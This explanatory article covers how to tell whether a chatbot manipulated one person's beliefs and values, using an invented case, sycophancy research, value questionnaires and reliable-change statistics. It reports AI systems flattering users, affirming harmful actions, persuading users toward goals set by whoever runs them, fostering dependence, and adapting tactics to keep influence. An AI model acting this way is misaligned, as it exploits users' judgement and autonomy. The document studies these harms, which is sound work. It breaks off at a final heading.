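# Detecting and reversing AI-driven manipulation of a person's beliefs and values

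## What must be shown before saying an AI manipulated someone

AI-driven manipulation is influence by an AI system, usually a chatbot, that changes what a person believes or cares about by unfair means. Researchers mostly study it by having many people talk to a chatbot and comparing the averages. A family, a doctor or a court instead needs to establish whether it happened to one particular person and whether anyone can undo it. Families have made similar accusations before, often accusing religious groups of brainwashing, but people have only recently begun taking so many private matters to a machine. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes people using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which the company had seen much less of a year earlier.

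In an invented case, Ruth, a 41-year-old mother of two, has talked with a chatbot every day for six months, at first about a dispute at work and then about most things. She is now convinced that her town's tap water is unsafe to drink, a belief she did not hold last spring. She has also begun to put her career ahead of her family. She has applied for a job in another city and says she gave too much of her thirties to other people. Her brother Martin says the chatbot manipulated her, but Ruth says she learned something.

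Martin's complaint covers two kinds of change. Ruth's conviction about the water is a belief, something she takes to be true. A researcher can measure it by asking her how confident she is, from 0 to 100, that the water is unsafe, and a laboratory can test the water. Her new ranking of work over family concerns her values, the broad goals, such as achievement or care for others, that guide a person's choices across situations. Ruth very likely still holds both goals, but her value priorities have changed. These are how much each goal matters to her relative to the other at a given time, and no laboratory test can show that she has them wrong. Psychologists also use the term attitude for how favourably a person views a particular thing, policy or person. Ruth's enthusiasm for the post in the other city and her growing irritation with Martin are both attitudes.

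Persuasion, in the broad sense, is any attempt to change someone's mind by communication, fair or unfair. Rational persuasion is the fair kind, which Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, describe as offering a person reasons she can think about and evaluate. Coercion instead restricts a person's options. If Ruth's husband threatened to take the children unless she withdrew her application, he would leave her only one reasonable choice without changing her opinion of the job. A chatbot that only talks has few ways to coerce someone.

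Much everyday influence is neither argument nor threat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives the example of dressing up for an interview, which nobody minds even though it shows the interviewer almost nothing about what the candidate is like day to day. So Martin cannot conclude that something was manipulation just because it was neither argument nor threat. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) contrasts an AI model that gives a person facts that help her make a good decision about her health with one that uses fear to push her into a harmful decision. The cases in Ruth's transcripts are probably less clear.

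### Whether manipulation needs intent

Philosophers have no agreed definition of manipulation. Some hold that it bypasses the target's reasoning, some that it is a form of trickery, and some that it is pressure too weak to count as coercion. For chatbots, the most important dispute is whether someone must intend the manipulation, a question that arises under all three accounts.

A chatbot that flatters people because its training rewarded flattery is a good test case for what counts as manipulation, and OpenAI accidentally released one. On 25 April 2025, the company updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and the new version was more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to flatter and agree with users. It validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that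 this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the update before its release had seemed to like it. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after the release.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains how rewarding popular answers can have this effect. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and further training makes the chatbot favour answers that score well. If people tend to prefer answers that accept their premises, the reward model learns to score agreement highly, and the chatbot learns to agree even when the premises are false. The paper proves that sycophancy grows when sycophantic answers are over-represented among the high-scoring answers the model could already produce.

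Susser and colleagues define manipulating someone as "intentionally and covertly influencing" her decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how she makes them. By this definition, the flattering chatbot did not manipulate Ruth, because nobody at OpenAI set out to weaken anyone's judgement. The requirement of covertness also has an odd result. If Ruth had read about sycophantic chatbots and knowingly kept talking to hers, the influence would no longer be hidden, so she would not count as manipulated however well the flattery worked on her. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, objects that a guilt trip can be open and still be manipulative. Susser and colleagues have a reply: the person laying on the guilt usually tried to hide the tactic and failed, and once the target sees it she can take it into account. This is plausible for guilt but less so for flattery, which people often notice and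 enjoy.

The trickery account, which the philosopher Robert Noggle developed, fits Ruth better in one respect. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises it, a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them, for example by inducing a false belief or unwarranted guilt. Ruth's inflated opinion of her own judgement would fall short in this way, but under this account it would result from manipulation only if someone was trying to produce it.

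Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, drops that requirement. He defines manipulation as influence that aims to be effective and whose method is not chosen to show the other person reasons. The manipulator need not want to deceive anyone and is indifferent to how the influence works. Klenk allows "aim" to mean function, so a recommender system tuned to hold attention can manipulate although it intends nothing. The flattering chatbot meets this definition because it praised Ruth's plan after praise had earned approval in training, regardless of whether the plan deserved it.

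This seems the better fit, but it has a drawback. Developers reward many things at once. OpenAI's list includes correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. All of these may have shaped a single reply to Ruth, and Klenk's definition gives no rule for working out how much each contributed.

The phrase "because its training rewarded flattery" is also a factual claim, and it may be false of a given model. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy at successive training stages in three open models. Before any training on human preferences, the models already showed at least 92% of the sycophancy they had after it. The preference stage raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*,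 found that models defer to a claim in the question even before they are trained as assistants, while the tendency to drop a correct answer when the user objects mostly arises in later training. If a chatbot copied its flattery from human writing, it is harder to argue that the flattery's function is to influence Ruth. So even a definition that doesn't require intent can depend on facts about training that Martin cannot see.

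Another approach is to keep the intent requirement but, as *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests, impute intent from the designers' aims, the product's purpose, the user's own intention or the foreseeable effects, the last of which is closer to negligence. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) offers a working definition under which the system itself could have intent if an observer can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. One sign would be that the system adapts its behaviour to keep its influence over a person. If Ruth announced that she would stop asking for career advice and the chatbot changed tactics to win her back, that would be some evidence of intent. If it praised her in the same way whatever she did, the flattery would look more like a habit.

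For a single case, it makes sense to separate the question of whether manipulation occurred from the question of whether anyone intended it. Manipulation can then mean influence that works by deceiving a person or by bypassing or exploiting weaknesses in her judgement. Intent bears on whom to blame, but the damage to Ruth's reasoning is the same even though nobody intended it. Neither question can be answered from the wording alone. Klenk points out that "you promised to give it to me!" can be part of a guilt trip or a harmless conversation.

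### What Martin would have to establish

His one accusation contains four claims:

1. Ruth's beliefs or value priorities changed.
2. Her conversations with the chatbot caused the change.
3. The chatbot did it by manipulative means.
4. A remedy would leave Ruth better off, by a standard she can accept.

Each needs its own evidence, and Martin can be right about one and wrong about the next.

Suppose Ruth's diary shows that she turned down evening work in the spring to be at home, so the change is real, but that her firm made her head of her department in May. The promotion could have made work matter more to her, and that may be why she started discussing her career with the chatbot. Carroll and colleagues point out that people change without anyone manipulating them, so some researchers try to estimate how a person would have changed without the system. Martin can't observe this directly,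 because Ruth did use the chatbot.

Now suppose her conviction about the water began the evening the chatbot directed her to the water company's own published readings, which showed lead above the legal limit. She read them, looked up the limit and drew the conclusion. The chatbot caused her belief by rational persuasion. The same could be true of her career decision, if what moved her was the chatbot asking how she wanted to spend the next twenty years, as a good friend might have.

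In a less innocent version, Ruth applies because the chatbot has told her for weeks that her talent is extraordinary. She gets the post. Martin shows her how the flattery came about, she rereads the transcripts and winces, and she still wants to go. The means were manipulative, but taking the job away would do her no good by any standard she accepts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a similar example of a teacher who manipulates a student into taking a class that later opens up new careers for her.

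*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes process harm from outcome harm. Manipulation always does process harm, because it fails to respect the target's own deliberation. Outcome harm depends on whether the manipulation succeeds and whether the result is bad for the target. What is left of Martin's complaint is process harm, which Ruth has suffered without outcome harm. That is a reason to complain to the company, but a poor reason to try to change Ruth back. *Autonomy and online manipulation* (Klenk and Hancock, 2019) adds that a person can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous. Anyone who says that Ruth can no longer decide for herself therefore has to show it with evidence about Ruth.

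An AI can also flatter someone throughout a conversation without changing their mind. In Akbulut and colleagues' experiments, how often a model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict whether it changed people's minds.

The words "by a standard she can accept" are there because Martin already has a standard, which is Ruth as she was in the spring. Carroll and colleagues explain that measuring harm from a person's starting point treats any significant change as damage, even though many changes do people good. An accuser may also mistake a choice that looks irrational to him for a manipulated one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a complaint of this kind by the writer Sarah Skwire about a book on sales tactics. She suggests that its authors called the tactics manipulative because the customers' choices looked irrational to them. Martin may likewise be assuming that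 something manipulated his sister because he would not move to another city for a job.

### How a chatbot comes to move someone

The simplest route is instructed persuasion, where whoever runs the chatbot gives it a goal, such as selling a water filter or winning a vote, and it argues for that goal whatever the user came to discuss. Google DeepMind's researchers had a model do this in their experiments. The intent is easy to locate because somebody wrote the instruction, but Martin has difficulty getting to see that instruction.

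A chatbot can strengthen a person's belief by agreeing with it, even if nobody instructed it to. Ruth brings it a half-formed resentment about how much her family asks of her, the chatbot affirms it, and she leaves more certain. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when the users described deception or something illegal. In three experiments with 2,405 people, a single interaction with a sycophantic AI made participants less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict with someone else. This closely resembles Ruth's case, although it concerns one conflict rather than a person's whole order of priorities.

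Factual beliefs can harden in a similar way. Perhaps the chatbot first told Ruth that the water was safe, then gave in when she objected. Ruth would naturally think her argument had persuaded it, but that may not be why it gave in. When an objection named another answer, most of the assistants that Yao and colleagues tested gave up firmly held answers about as readily as loosely held ones. Agreement also makes it harder to establish what caused Ruth's belief, because she supplied the idea herself and the chatbot only strengthened it.

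Dependence takes longer to develop. Ruth finds the chatbot easier to talk to than Martin, so she consults it more and has fewer conversations in which anyone disagrees with her. The 2025 preprint of Cheng and colleagues' study gives a reason to expect this. Participants rated the sycophantic answers as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again, though stated willingness doesn't establish that they would rely on it daily for six months. OpenAI named emotional over-reliance among the risks of its sycophantic update but did not report how many users it affected. Carroll and colleagues observe that a recommender system cannot get anyone addicted in a single step but might do so over many. The same could be true of a chatbot, so someone checking Ruth's transcripts one reply at a time might find nothing to object to.

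## Recording a person's beliefs and values in advance

To test Martin's first claim, that Ruth has changed, someone has to know what she believed and cared about before she began using the chatbot. Asking her now is unreliable because people are poor at remembering opinions they have since dropped. A personal baseline, meaning a record of one person's beliefs and values made before the suspected influence, avoids this problem because it doesn't rely on memory.

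### How people remember opinions they have dropped

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a 1973 experiment by Goethals and Reckman that resembles Ruth's situation. The experimenters asked high school students for their opinions on 30 social issues, including whether to bus children to other schools for racial integration. A week or two later, they put students who agreed about busing into groups of three and added a fourth student, secretly working for them, who argued persistently for the other side. Most of the students who had supported busing ended up opposing it, and those who had opposed it softened their views a great deal.

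Goethals and Reckman then asked all the students to recall their original answers, warning them that the researchers would check. Students in the control group remembered accurately. The former supporters of busing remembered having opposed it, and more strongly than the original opponents remembered opposing it. None of the students said the discussion had changed their position. If Ruth is like them, she may say sincerely that she always had doubts about the water.

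That was one argument about one issue among teenagers. Outside the laboratory the errors are usually smaller, but they run in the same direction. *Can Voters Predict Changes in Their Own Attitudes?* (Lowenthal and Loewenstein, 2001) summarises a study by Markus (1986), which used interviews with American parents and their children from 1973 and 1982. In 1982 people also reported what they remembered saying in 1973. Their views had been fairly stable, but they still overestimated how stable. The paper also cites a study that followed voters from 1972 to 1976. About 22% changed their party allegiance, and 91% of those who changed said that they had not.

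Grady, Ditto and colleagues (2023), in *From Primary to Presidency*, measured how far people misremember their earlier views. In May 2016 they asked 602 Americans to rate the presidential candidates from 0 to 100. Just before the election, 414 of them rated the candidates again and tried to recall their ratings from May. Their current ratings predicted their recalled ratings better than their original ratings did. Democrats who had wanted a nominee other than Hillary Clinton gave her 42 on average in May and 51 in the autumn, when they remembered having given her 47. The people most confident in their memories relied most on their present views. When the researchers later explained this bias, only 24% accepted that it might have affected them.

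But about nine in ten of the Democrats correctly remembered whether they had supported Clinton in the primary. People seem to remember a plain choice better than how strongly they felt. So Ruth's memory that she drank from the tap last spring is probably more reliable than her memory of how safe she thought the water was.

It also doesn't help much that Ruth can defend her views well. Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and their colleagues in Sweden study choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that someone has swapped their answer for another and go on to justify the new one. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Hall, Johansson and Strandberg had 160 people rate their agreement with 12 moral statements on a paper form. When participants turned the page, part of it came away, which reversed the meaning of two statements but left the ratings in place. The researchers then asked them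 to explain their answers. 69% accepted at least one reversed answer, and 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original answer at least once. *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (2013), by the same group, used a similar method on Swedish voters during an election campaign. The voters caught no more than 22% of the altered answers.

Few people will see a need for a baseline, because they underestimate how much they will change. Lowenthal and Loewenstein interviewed Pennsylvania voters in August 1996 and reached 163 of them again in October. Their ratings of issues and candidates had changed more than they had predicted, and more than they later recalled.

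### What to record, and who should keep it

A list of specific beliefs will always miss most of what later matters. Nobody could have guessed last spring, for example, that Ruth would come to worry about tap water. It therefore makes sense to include some general beliefs that many others rest on, such as whether she trusts official safety tests, whose advice she would take about her health, and how good she thinks her judgement is compared with that of the people around her. The list should also include a few subjects she is unlikely to discuss with a chatbot. These can later serve as a comparison, showing how much her beliefs change without the chatbot's influence. Values are easier to cover in advance, because a questionnaire about broad goals can detect a shift from family to career without mentioning a specific choice, such as a job in another city.

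With ratings from 0 to 100, a reader can compare a person's answers in spring and autumn, and a written reason for each rating helps to show what the person meant by it. Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, had 20 people complete a values questionnaire and later go through their answers in an interview. One participant realised she had misread some of the questions. Another had struggled to say whether she wanted her country to be "secure and stable", because agreeing might make her sound like a Republican. A third attributed her answers to a Korean habit of picking something in the middle. If one of these participants had answered differently six months later, nobody could have told from the numbers alone whether her values had changed or she had read the question differently.

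The reasons a person records may also differ from what caused their beliefs. Nisbett and Wilson argue that people cannot observe the real process behind their judgements, so they often explain them using general ideas about what would plausibly cause such a judgement. If Ruth writes in the spring that the water is safe "because the company tests it", that is good evidence that she accepted this argument, but weaker evidence that it was why she believed the water was safe.

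Asking several questions on each point reduces the effect of one misreading, but a long form makes careless answers more likely. The standard values questionnaire described below uses three questions for each value, and Yun and colleagues allowed 20 minutes for it along with a few personal questions. If two dozen statements of belief were added, with the most important ones worded in two ways, the form would still take less than an hour. This length is only a reasonable guess, because no study has established the best length for this purpose.

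Ruth should complete the record at least twice before the influence begins. Rahman, Sadek and Desai explain in *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) that a person's broad order of values generally changes over years, while the priorities she reports at a given moment depend on what is on her mind. If Ruth had answered only once, in a week when one of her children was ill, she might have ranked her family further above her career than she usually did. Two sittings a month apart would also give a rough first estimate of how much her answers vary by chance. After that, every few months is probably enough. If the sittings are too close together, she may repeat the answers she remembers. Rahman and colleagues had to measure people three times in one study, so they used parallel forms, which measure the same values with different questions.

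The company that runs the chatbot should not hold the only copy of Ruth's baseline, because it would be keeping the evidence against itself. Martin is also a poor choice because he is the accuser. Ruth can keep it, but others may then wonder whether she has edited it, and she may wonder the same about a copy held by anyone else. Someone who doctored the baseline could mislead a court about Ruth and also change her mind. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018), Strandberg, Hall, Johansson and colleagues secretly altered some of the participants' answers and showed them the altered versions. Participants corrected only about half of the alterations. A week later, their attitudes were still shifted towards the false answers, and the shift was larger among those who had been asked to give reasons for them.

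Ruth could encrypt the file, keep the password and leave a dated copy with a solicitor or doctor. Alternatively, she could deposit only a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters computed from the file. Any edit to the file would produce a different string, so whoever holds the hash could confirm that the file was unaltered without seeing its contents.

### Measuring value priorities with the PVQ-RR

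The Portrait Values Questionnaire, developed by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, is one of the most widely used instruments for recording values. Its revised version, the PVQ-RR, has 57 short descriptions of a person, three for each of nineteen values. Respondents rate how much each description, such as "It is important to them to be wealthy", resembles them, from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me).

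Schwartz arranges the nineteen values in a circle. Neighbouring values tend to go together, and values on opposite sides tend to conflict. They form four higher-order groups:

- **Openness to Change**, which includes independence of thought and a taste for novelty
- **Self-Enhancement**, which includes achievement and power
- **Conservation**, which includes security and tradition
- **Self-Transcendence**, which includes care for the people close to one and concern for everyone else

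Self-Enhancement lies opposite Self-Transcendence, so what Martin alleges is a shift from one side of the circle to the other.

The scoring starts with the average of the three answers for each value. It then subtracts the person's own average across all 57 answers:

centred score = average for the value − average for all 57 answers

The subtraction corrects for differences in how people use the scale. Without it, someone who marks almost everything 5 or 6 would seem to hold every value more strongly than someone who keeps to the middle. The result measures Ruth's value priorities.

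Suppose that in the spring Ruth's answers add up to 240, an average of 4.21. Her three answers on achievement average 4.33 and her three on caring for those close to her average 5.67, so her centred scores are 0.12 and 1.46. By the autumn she has raised her achievement answers by four points in total and changed no others. Her overall average is now 4.28, and both values have a centred score of 1.39.

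Career now scores as high as family, as Martin said. But the score for care has dropped slightly, although Ruth gave the same answers about it. This happens because the scores are centred, so when one value rises, all the others must fall a little. Anyone who saw only these scores might wrongly tell Ruth that she cares less about her children than before. The record should therefore include her original answers as well as the scores.

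The questionnaire also measures some values better than others. Yun and colleagues calculated how well the three answers for each value agreed with one another, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.76 for achievement and 0.65 for care, but only 0.18 for freedom of thought. These figures are rough because they come from 20 people, but a claim that an AI had changed how much someone valued freedom of thought would need more evidence than answers to those three questions.

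### When nobody made a record

Ruth, like almost everyone, has no baseline, so Martin will have to piece one together from existing records. Old messages and diaries are the best place to start, because she wrote them at the time and had no reason to think about this dispute. A text from last March about filling the children's bottles at the kitchen tap would be good evidence that she thought the water was safe then. Her diary entry about turning down evening work shows her acting on a value even when it meant giving something up. But people write about what is bothering them and adjust it to the reader, so a year of messages to a colleague could make it look as if Ruth cared only about her job.

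Relatives can fill some of the gaps because they saw Ruth do things she would not have thought to write down. But their memories can also be wrong. Lowenthal and Loewenstein describe the psychologist Michael Ross's theory that people reconstruct an old opinion by starting from their present one and adjusting for how much they think they are likely to have changed. Usually they assume they have changed little. When they expect a change, they can remember one that never happened. Markus found that parents believed their political views had shifted more than their children's had, although the shifts did not differ significantly.

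Ross's theory concerns people's memories of themselves, but it probably applies to memories of a sister too. Martin is convinced that a chatbot transformed Ruth, so he may remember her as a more devoted mother than the one he knew. Ruth could make the same mistake if she came to agree with him, and former members' accounts of their time in a religious group have the same problem. It would help to ask several relatives separately, before they have discussed it with each other, and to ask for particular events. Other people can check a claim like "She missed the conference in April because of the school play", but not one like "she always put the children first".

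The newest substitute is to have an AI infer a person's values from their writing. In Yun and colleagues' study, 20 people in their twenties chatted with a companion called Day, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4. On average, each person sent it about 159 messages over 24 days. Day's instructions were to behave like a curious friend and did not mention values. An AI then read each person's conversations and filled in the PVQ-RR values questionnaire for them.

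The AI gave exactly the same answer as the person 30% of the time and came within one point 64% of the time, though random guesses on the six-point scale would come within one point up to half the time. Accuracy varied a lot by value. On a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the AI scored 0.41 for achievement and 0.33 for care, the two values at issue in Ruth's case, but 0.08 for the security of society.

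Eighteen of the 20 participants agreed that the AI's map of their conversations represented their values accurately. But when they compared two charts of their values without knowing which was which, 15 preferred the one based on their questionnaire answers and five preferred the AI's. Some of the five had a reason for their choice, such as having misread the questionnaire. One participant said the AI had detected a wish to be rich that he had been talking himself out of.

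A person's agreement with an AI's description of them is weak evidence that it is accurate, as the choice-blindness studies would suggest. The AI rated one man's concern for his country's security at 2 out of 6, while he had rated it at 5. He had never mentioned the subject. After reading the AI's explanation he said, "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it." He may have learned something about himself, but he may also have been swayed by a fluent explanation. The AI scored another man three points lower on wealth than he scored himself, based partly on a cheap kebab he had eaten for lunch.

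Treating silence as indifference would be a serious problem in Ruth's case because she first used the chatbot for a dispute at work. An AI reading only those early conversations might conclude that she was devoted to her career and barely thought about her family. If she later talked more about her children, the AI could report that she had become more family-minded, when only the subject had changed. Her emails and messages from before she used the chatbot would be better evidence because the chatbot had no part in them. If Ruth also completes the questionnaire, she should do so before seeing the AI's version of her.

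### How a baseline can mislead or do harm

Even a well-kept baseline can change what it measures. Rahman and colleagues note that asking people to reflect on their values can change the priorities they report. Asking for written reasons may make this worse. In the 2018 choice-blindness study, the people who argued for the false answers shifted furthest, and it seems likely that arguing for a true answer also strengthens it. The first sitting might make Ruth more attached to her family. It would be sensible to collect all the ratings before asking for reasons, and to ask for reasons for only a few of them.

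A baseline can also start too late. If Ruth had filled one in three months after she began using the chatbot, when she was already half-convinced about the water, comparing it with her views in the autumn would have shown only the second half of the change. Her half-formed conviction would also have looked like her normal view, so anyone trying to restore her original beliefs would have aimed to restore that conviction instead. A late record is still useful for detecting later changes, as long as it gives the date she started using the chatbot. Someone who has talked to chatbots since childhood may have no earlier beliefs and values to record.

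The most serious drawback is that a list of what Ruth cares about is also a guide to persuading her. A company that knew how highly she rated achievement, and how little she trusted official tests, would know what to praise and which fears to mention. It would not need much data. In another part of their study, Yun and colleagues gave an AI only a person's nineteen value scores and had it answer questions as that person. On a question about wealth and the duties of the rich, participants gave these answers 4.85 out of 6 for how well they resembled them, compared with 3.55 for answers built from random values. The researchers did not test whether such a profile helps an AI persuade anyone, but they warn of "weaponized empathy", in which a system uses its apparent understanding of a person to steer her. Of their 20 participants, 17 worried about companies building profiles of this kind.

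So Ruth should not store her baseline in a chatbot's memory or paste it into a conversation to ask what it means. Martin does not need all of it either. If they disagree about the water and the job, she can share her answers on those two subjects and keep the rest to herself. Her written reasons will probably mention her husband, her children and Martin, who never agreed to be included, so she should leave out anything about them that she would not want a stranger to read.

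## Telling a real change from measurement noise

Suppose Ruth had recorded a baseline in the spring, putting her confidence that the tap water was safe at 80 out of 100, and in the autumn she put it at 50. The drop alone wouldn't prove Martin's first claim, though he would say it does. People who answer the same question twice often give different numbers even when their opinion hasn't changed, because they misread a word, are in a bad mood, or can't really tell a 70 from an 80. Before looking for a cause, someone has to work out how far Ruth's answer could have moved by chance.

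### How big the difference has to be

Psychotherapy researchers have the same problem. A trial can show that the average client improved without showing which clients did. *Clinical Significance* (Jacobson and Truax, 1991) describes a test for individual clients, the reliable change index. It compares the difference between a person's two scores with the differences that measurement error alone would produce.

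The calculation uses the standard deviation (SD), which measures how widely people's answers spread around the average, and the question's retest reliability, r. Reliability is the share of the variance (the SD squared) that comes from real differences between people. It is 1 for a question with no error and 0 for a question that everyone answers at random.

The rest of the variance, SD² × (1 − r), is error. Ruth's change contains the errors of two answers. If those errors are independent, their variances add up to 2 × SD² × (1 − r). The square root gives the typical size of a difference that comes from error alone:

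standard error of the difference = SD × √(2(1 − r))

reliable change index = (later score − earlier score) ÷ standard error of the difference

If the errors follow a bell curve, 95% of people who haven't changed will get an index between −1.96 and 1.96. Jacobson and Truax treat anything outside that range as real change. In their example, a client goes from 32.5 to 47.5 on a scale with an SD of 7.5 and a reliability of 0.80. The standard error is 4.74, so the index is 3.16, which they count as real change.

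Both scores contain error, which is easy to forget. *Reliable Change Index (RCI)* recounts that the inventors of the index allowed for the error in only one score in their 1984 formula and accepted a correction two years later. This mistake makes the threshold almost 30% too low.

Suppose answers about the water have a standard deviation of 25 points and a reliability of 0.7. The standard error of the difference between two answers is then 25 × √(2 × (1 − 0.7)), or about 19.4 points. A change must exceed 1.96 times that, or about 38 points, to be distinguished from measurement noise at the 95% level. Ruth's answer fell by only 30 points, so the change could be noise.

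The SD is invented, but the reliability is realistic. Hout and Hastings (2012), in *Reliability and Stability Estimates for the GSS Core Items*, estimated reliability for 265 questions in the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. The median was 0.71 for beliefs and values and 0.66 for attitudes. By subject, reliability ranged from 0.49 for beliefs about race to 0.84 for beliefs about sex. With an SD of 25, the threshold would be 49 points for a reliability of 0.49 and 28 points for 0.84.

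Asking several equivalent questions and averaging the answers helps, because independent errors partly cancel out. The standard error shrinks by the square root of the number of questions:

| Questions averaged | Change needed to pass | Chance of detecting a real change of 13 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 points | about 1 in 10 |
| 5 | 17 points | about 1 in 3 |
| 10 | 12 points | a little over half |

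The last column uses 13 points because, in some experiments, conversations with an AI have moved people's beliefs by 12 to 14 points on average. An experiment with 400 people can easily detect an average shift of that size, because the standard error of the average change on a single question is only about one point. But a 13-point shift in one person's answer to one question is well within the noise, so researchers can be sure that a chatbot moved people without being able to tell which ones.

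A 95% threshold also counts one unchanged answer in twenty as a change. If Martin compared Ruth's spring and autumn answers to 40 separate statements, about two would appear to have changed even if her beliefs hadn't. So he has to specify which beliefs he is testing before he looks at the scores.

The same test applies to values. In the earlier example, Ruth's centred score for achievement rose by 1.27. If the SD is 1 and the reliability is 0.76, as Yun and colleagues' figure for achievement suggests, the threshold is 1.36, so her rise falls just short even though it looked decisive.

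### When the formula is too generous

The figures for five and ten questions assume that all the answers shift together. Suppose the chatbot convinced Ruth that there was lead in the water but didn't change her trust in the water company or in official tests. One answer out of five falls by 40 points, the average falls by only 8, and the test misses a large and specific change. Averaging only works when the questions are rewordings of one another.

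They also assume independent errors, which is probably the weakest assumption. If Ruth is anxious on the day, all ten answers may come out lower, and averaging can't remove an error that they share. If a fifth of the error variance is common to all the answers in a sitting, the threshold for ten questions rises from 12 points to 20, and adding more questions can't bring it below 17. Asking on a second day helps more than adding questions on the first.

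Measurement error can also arise because taking a survey changes how people answer it later. *Panel Conditioning in the General Social Survey* (Halpern-Manners, Warren and Torche, 2017) found convincing evidence of this effect for at least some of the survey's questions.

### Regression to the mean

An unusually high or low score tends to come before one nearer the average. Suppose people on average rate the safety of their water at 60, and Ruth's spring rating was 95. A rating that high is more likely to contain an upward error than a downward one. Jacobson and Truax give a formula for estimating the score without its error:

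estimated true score = r × observed score + (1 − r) × group average

For Ruth this is 0.7 × 95 + 0.3 × 60, or 84.5. If her opinion doesn't change, her next rating will be about ten points lower on average.

This can reverse the result. Suppose her autumn rating is 55. Her fall of 40 points exceeds the ordinary index's threshold of 38, so it counts as a reliable change. But she is only 29.5 points below her expected rating of 84.5, and about 95% of unchanged people who had started at 95 would land within 35 points of that expected rating. On this version of the test, she hasn't reliably changed. *Reliable change and the reliable change index*, a review of the method, notes that there are several ways to do the calculation and recommends reporting full details of the one used. In a family dispute, Martin and Ruth should also agree on the formula before they see the scores, so that neither can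 choose one for the result it gives.

Regression to the mean also makes remedies look more effective than they are, because a family is most likely to step in when someone's views seem most extreme. If Ruth rates the water at 5 that week, her expected rating next time is 21.5. Whoever talked to her in between may take credit for a 16.5-point recovery that was expected anyway.

The group average should come from people like Ruth. If her neighbours mostly rate their water at 90, a rating of 95 isn't unusual, and we should expect much less regression.

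### Response shift

Sometimes a person's view stays the same while her use of the scale changes, which researchers call response shift. In the spring, Ruth may have used 95 to mean "I drink tap water without thinking". After months of talking to a chatbot that attaches a probability to everything, she decides that 95% is too confident for any claim about plumbing. She now writes 75, although she still drinks the water.

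One way to check for this is to ask Ruth where she would put her spring opinion on the scale as she uses it today. But this depends on her memory of an old opinion, and the busing experiment showed that such memories are unreliable. It's safer to have her rate the same example at every sitting. She could read about an imaginary neighbour who drinks the tap water but filters it for her baby, and rate how safe that neighbour thinks it is. If the neighbour's rating falls by 20 points along with Ruth's own, she is probably using the scale differently. Asking what she drinks is another good check.

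Response shift can hide a change as well. Someone who has become much more ambitious may compare herself with more ambitious people and give the same answer as before.

### How panel studies separate noise from change

To estimate the reliability in the formula, researchers can question the same people at least three times (a panel study) and make some assumptions about how people change. Two rounds aren't enough, because a low correlation between the two sets of answers could mean either that the question is unreliable or that people changed their minds.

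In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse showed how serious the problem was by comparing Americans' answers to the same policy questions in several interviews over four years. On a typical question, only about 65% of people took the same side in two successive interviews, when 50% would have done so by chance. Answers from the first interview predicted those in the third as well as answers from the second did. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the more recent answers should have predicted better.

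Converse concluded that a minority had firm opinions and almost everyone else was answering more or less at random. This explanation fitted the data almost perfectly for the most abstract question, about the roles of government and private business in housing and electrical power. He estimated that fewer than one in five Americans had a real opinion on it. People who had brought up an issue themselves elsewhere in the interview gave much steadier answers about it.

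This matters for Ruth because the reliable change index assumes that everyone answers with the same amount of error. If she had never thought about the water before last spring, a baseline answer of 80 might have been little better than a guess. Her conviction in the autumn could then be her first opinion on the subject. The chatbot might still have used unfair means to give her that opinion, but there would be no earlier belief to restore.

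The sociologist David Heise worked out in 1969 how to use a third measurement to estimate reliability. In his model, the correlation between two rounds is the reliability multiplied by the stability of people's real views between them. The correlation between the first and third rounds is the reliability multiplied by both stabilities. Reliability therefore enters each correlation once. If you multiply the correlation for rounds one and two by the correlation for rounds two and three, you count it twice, and dividing by the correlation for rounds one and three leaves it on its own:

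reliability = (r₁₂ × r₂₃) ÷ r₁₃

*The Hierarchy of Consistency Revisited* (2019) gives an example with correlations of 0.64, 0.32 and 0.256. The reliability is 0.64 × 0.32 ÷ 0.256, or 0.8. Dividing the first two correlations by 0.8 gives stabilities of 0.8 and 0.4, so people's real views changed much more in the second interval. If all three correlations had been 0.6, the reliability would be 0.6 and the stability 1, meaning that every difference was noise, a pattern much like the one in Converse's data.

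Hout and Hastings estimated their reliabilities with Heise's method, which assumes that a person's original view affects her latest one only through the view she held in between, and that reliability is the same in every round. *Stability of three-wave simplex estimates of reliability* shows that even minor departures from the assumed pattern of change can bias the result badly, and that estimates vary widely from sample to sample when views are unstable. For one question, Hout and Hastings got a reliability of 10, though reliability cannot exceed 1. Heise's method also needs correlations across many people, so nobody can run it on Ruth alone, but it does provide an r for her formula.

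### Whether changes last

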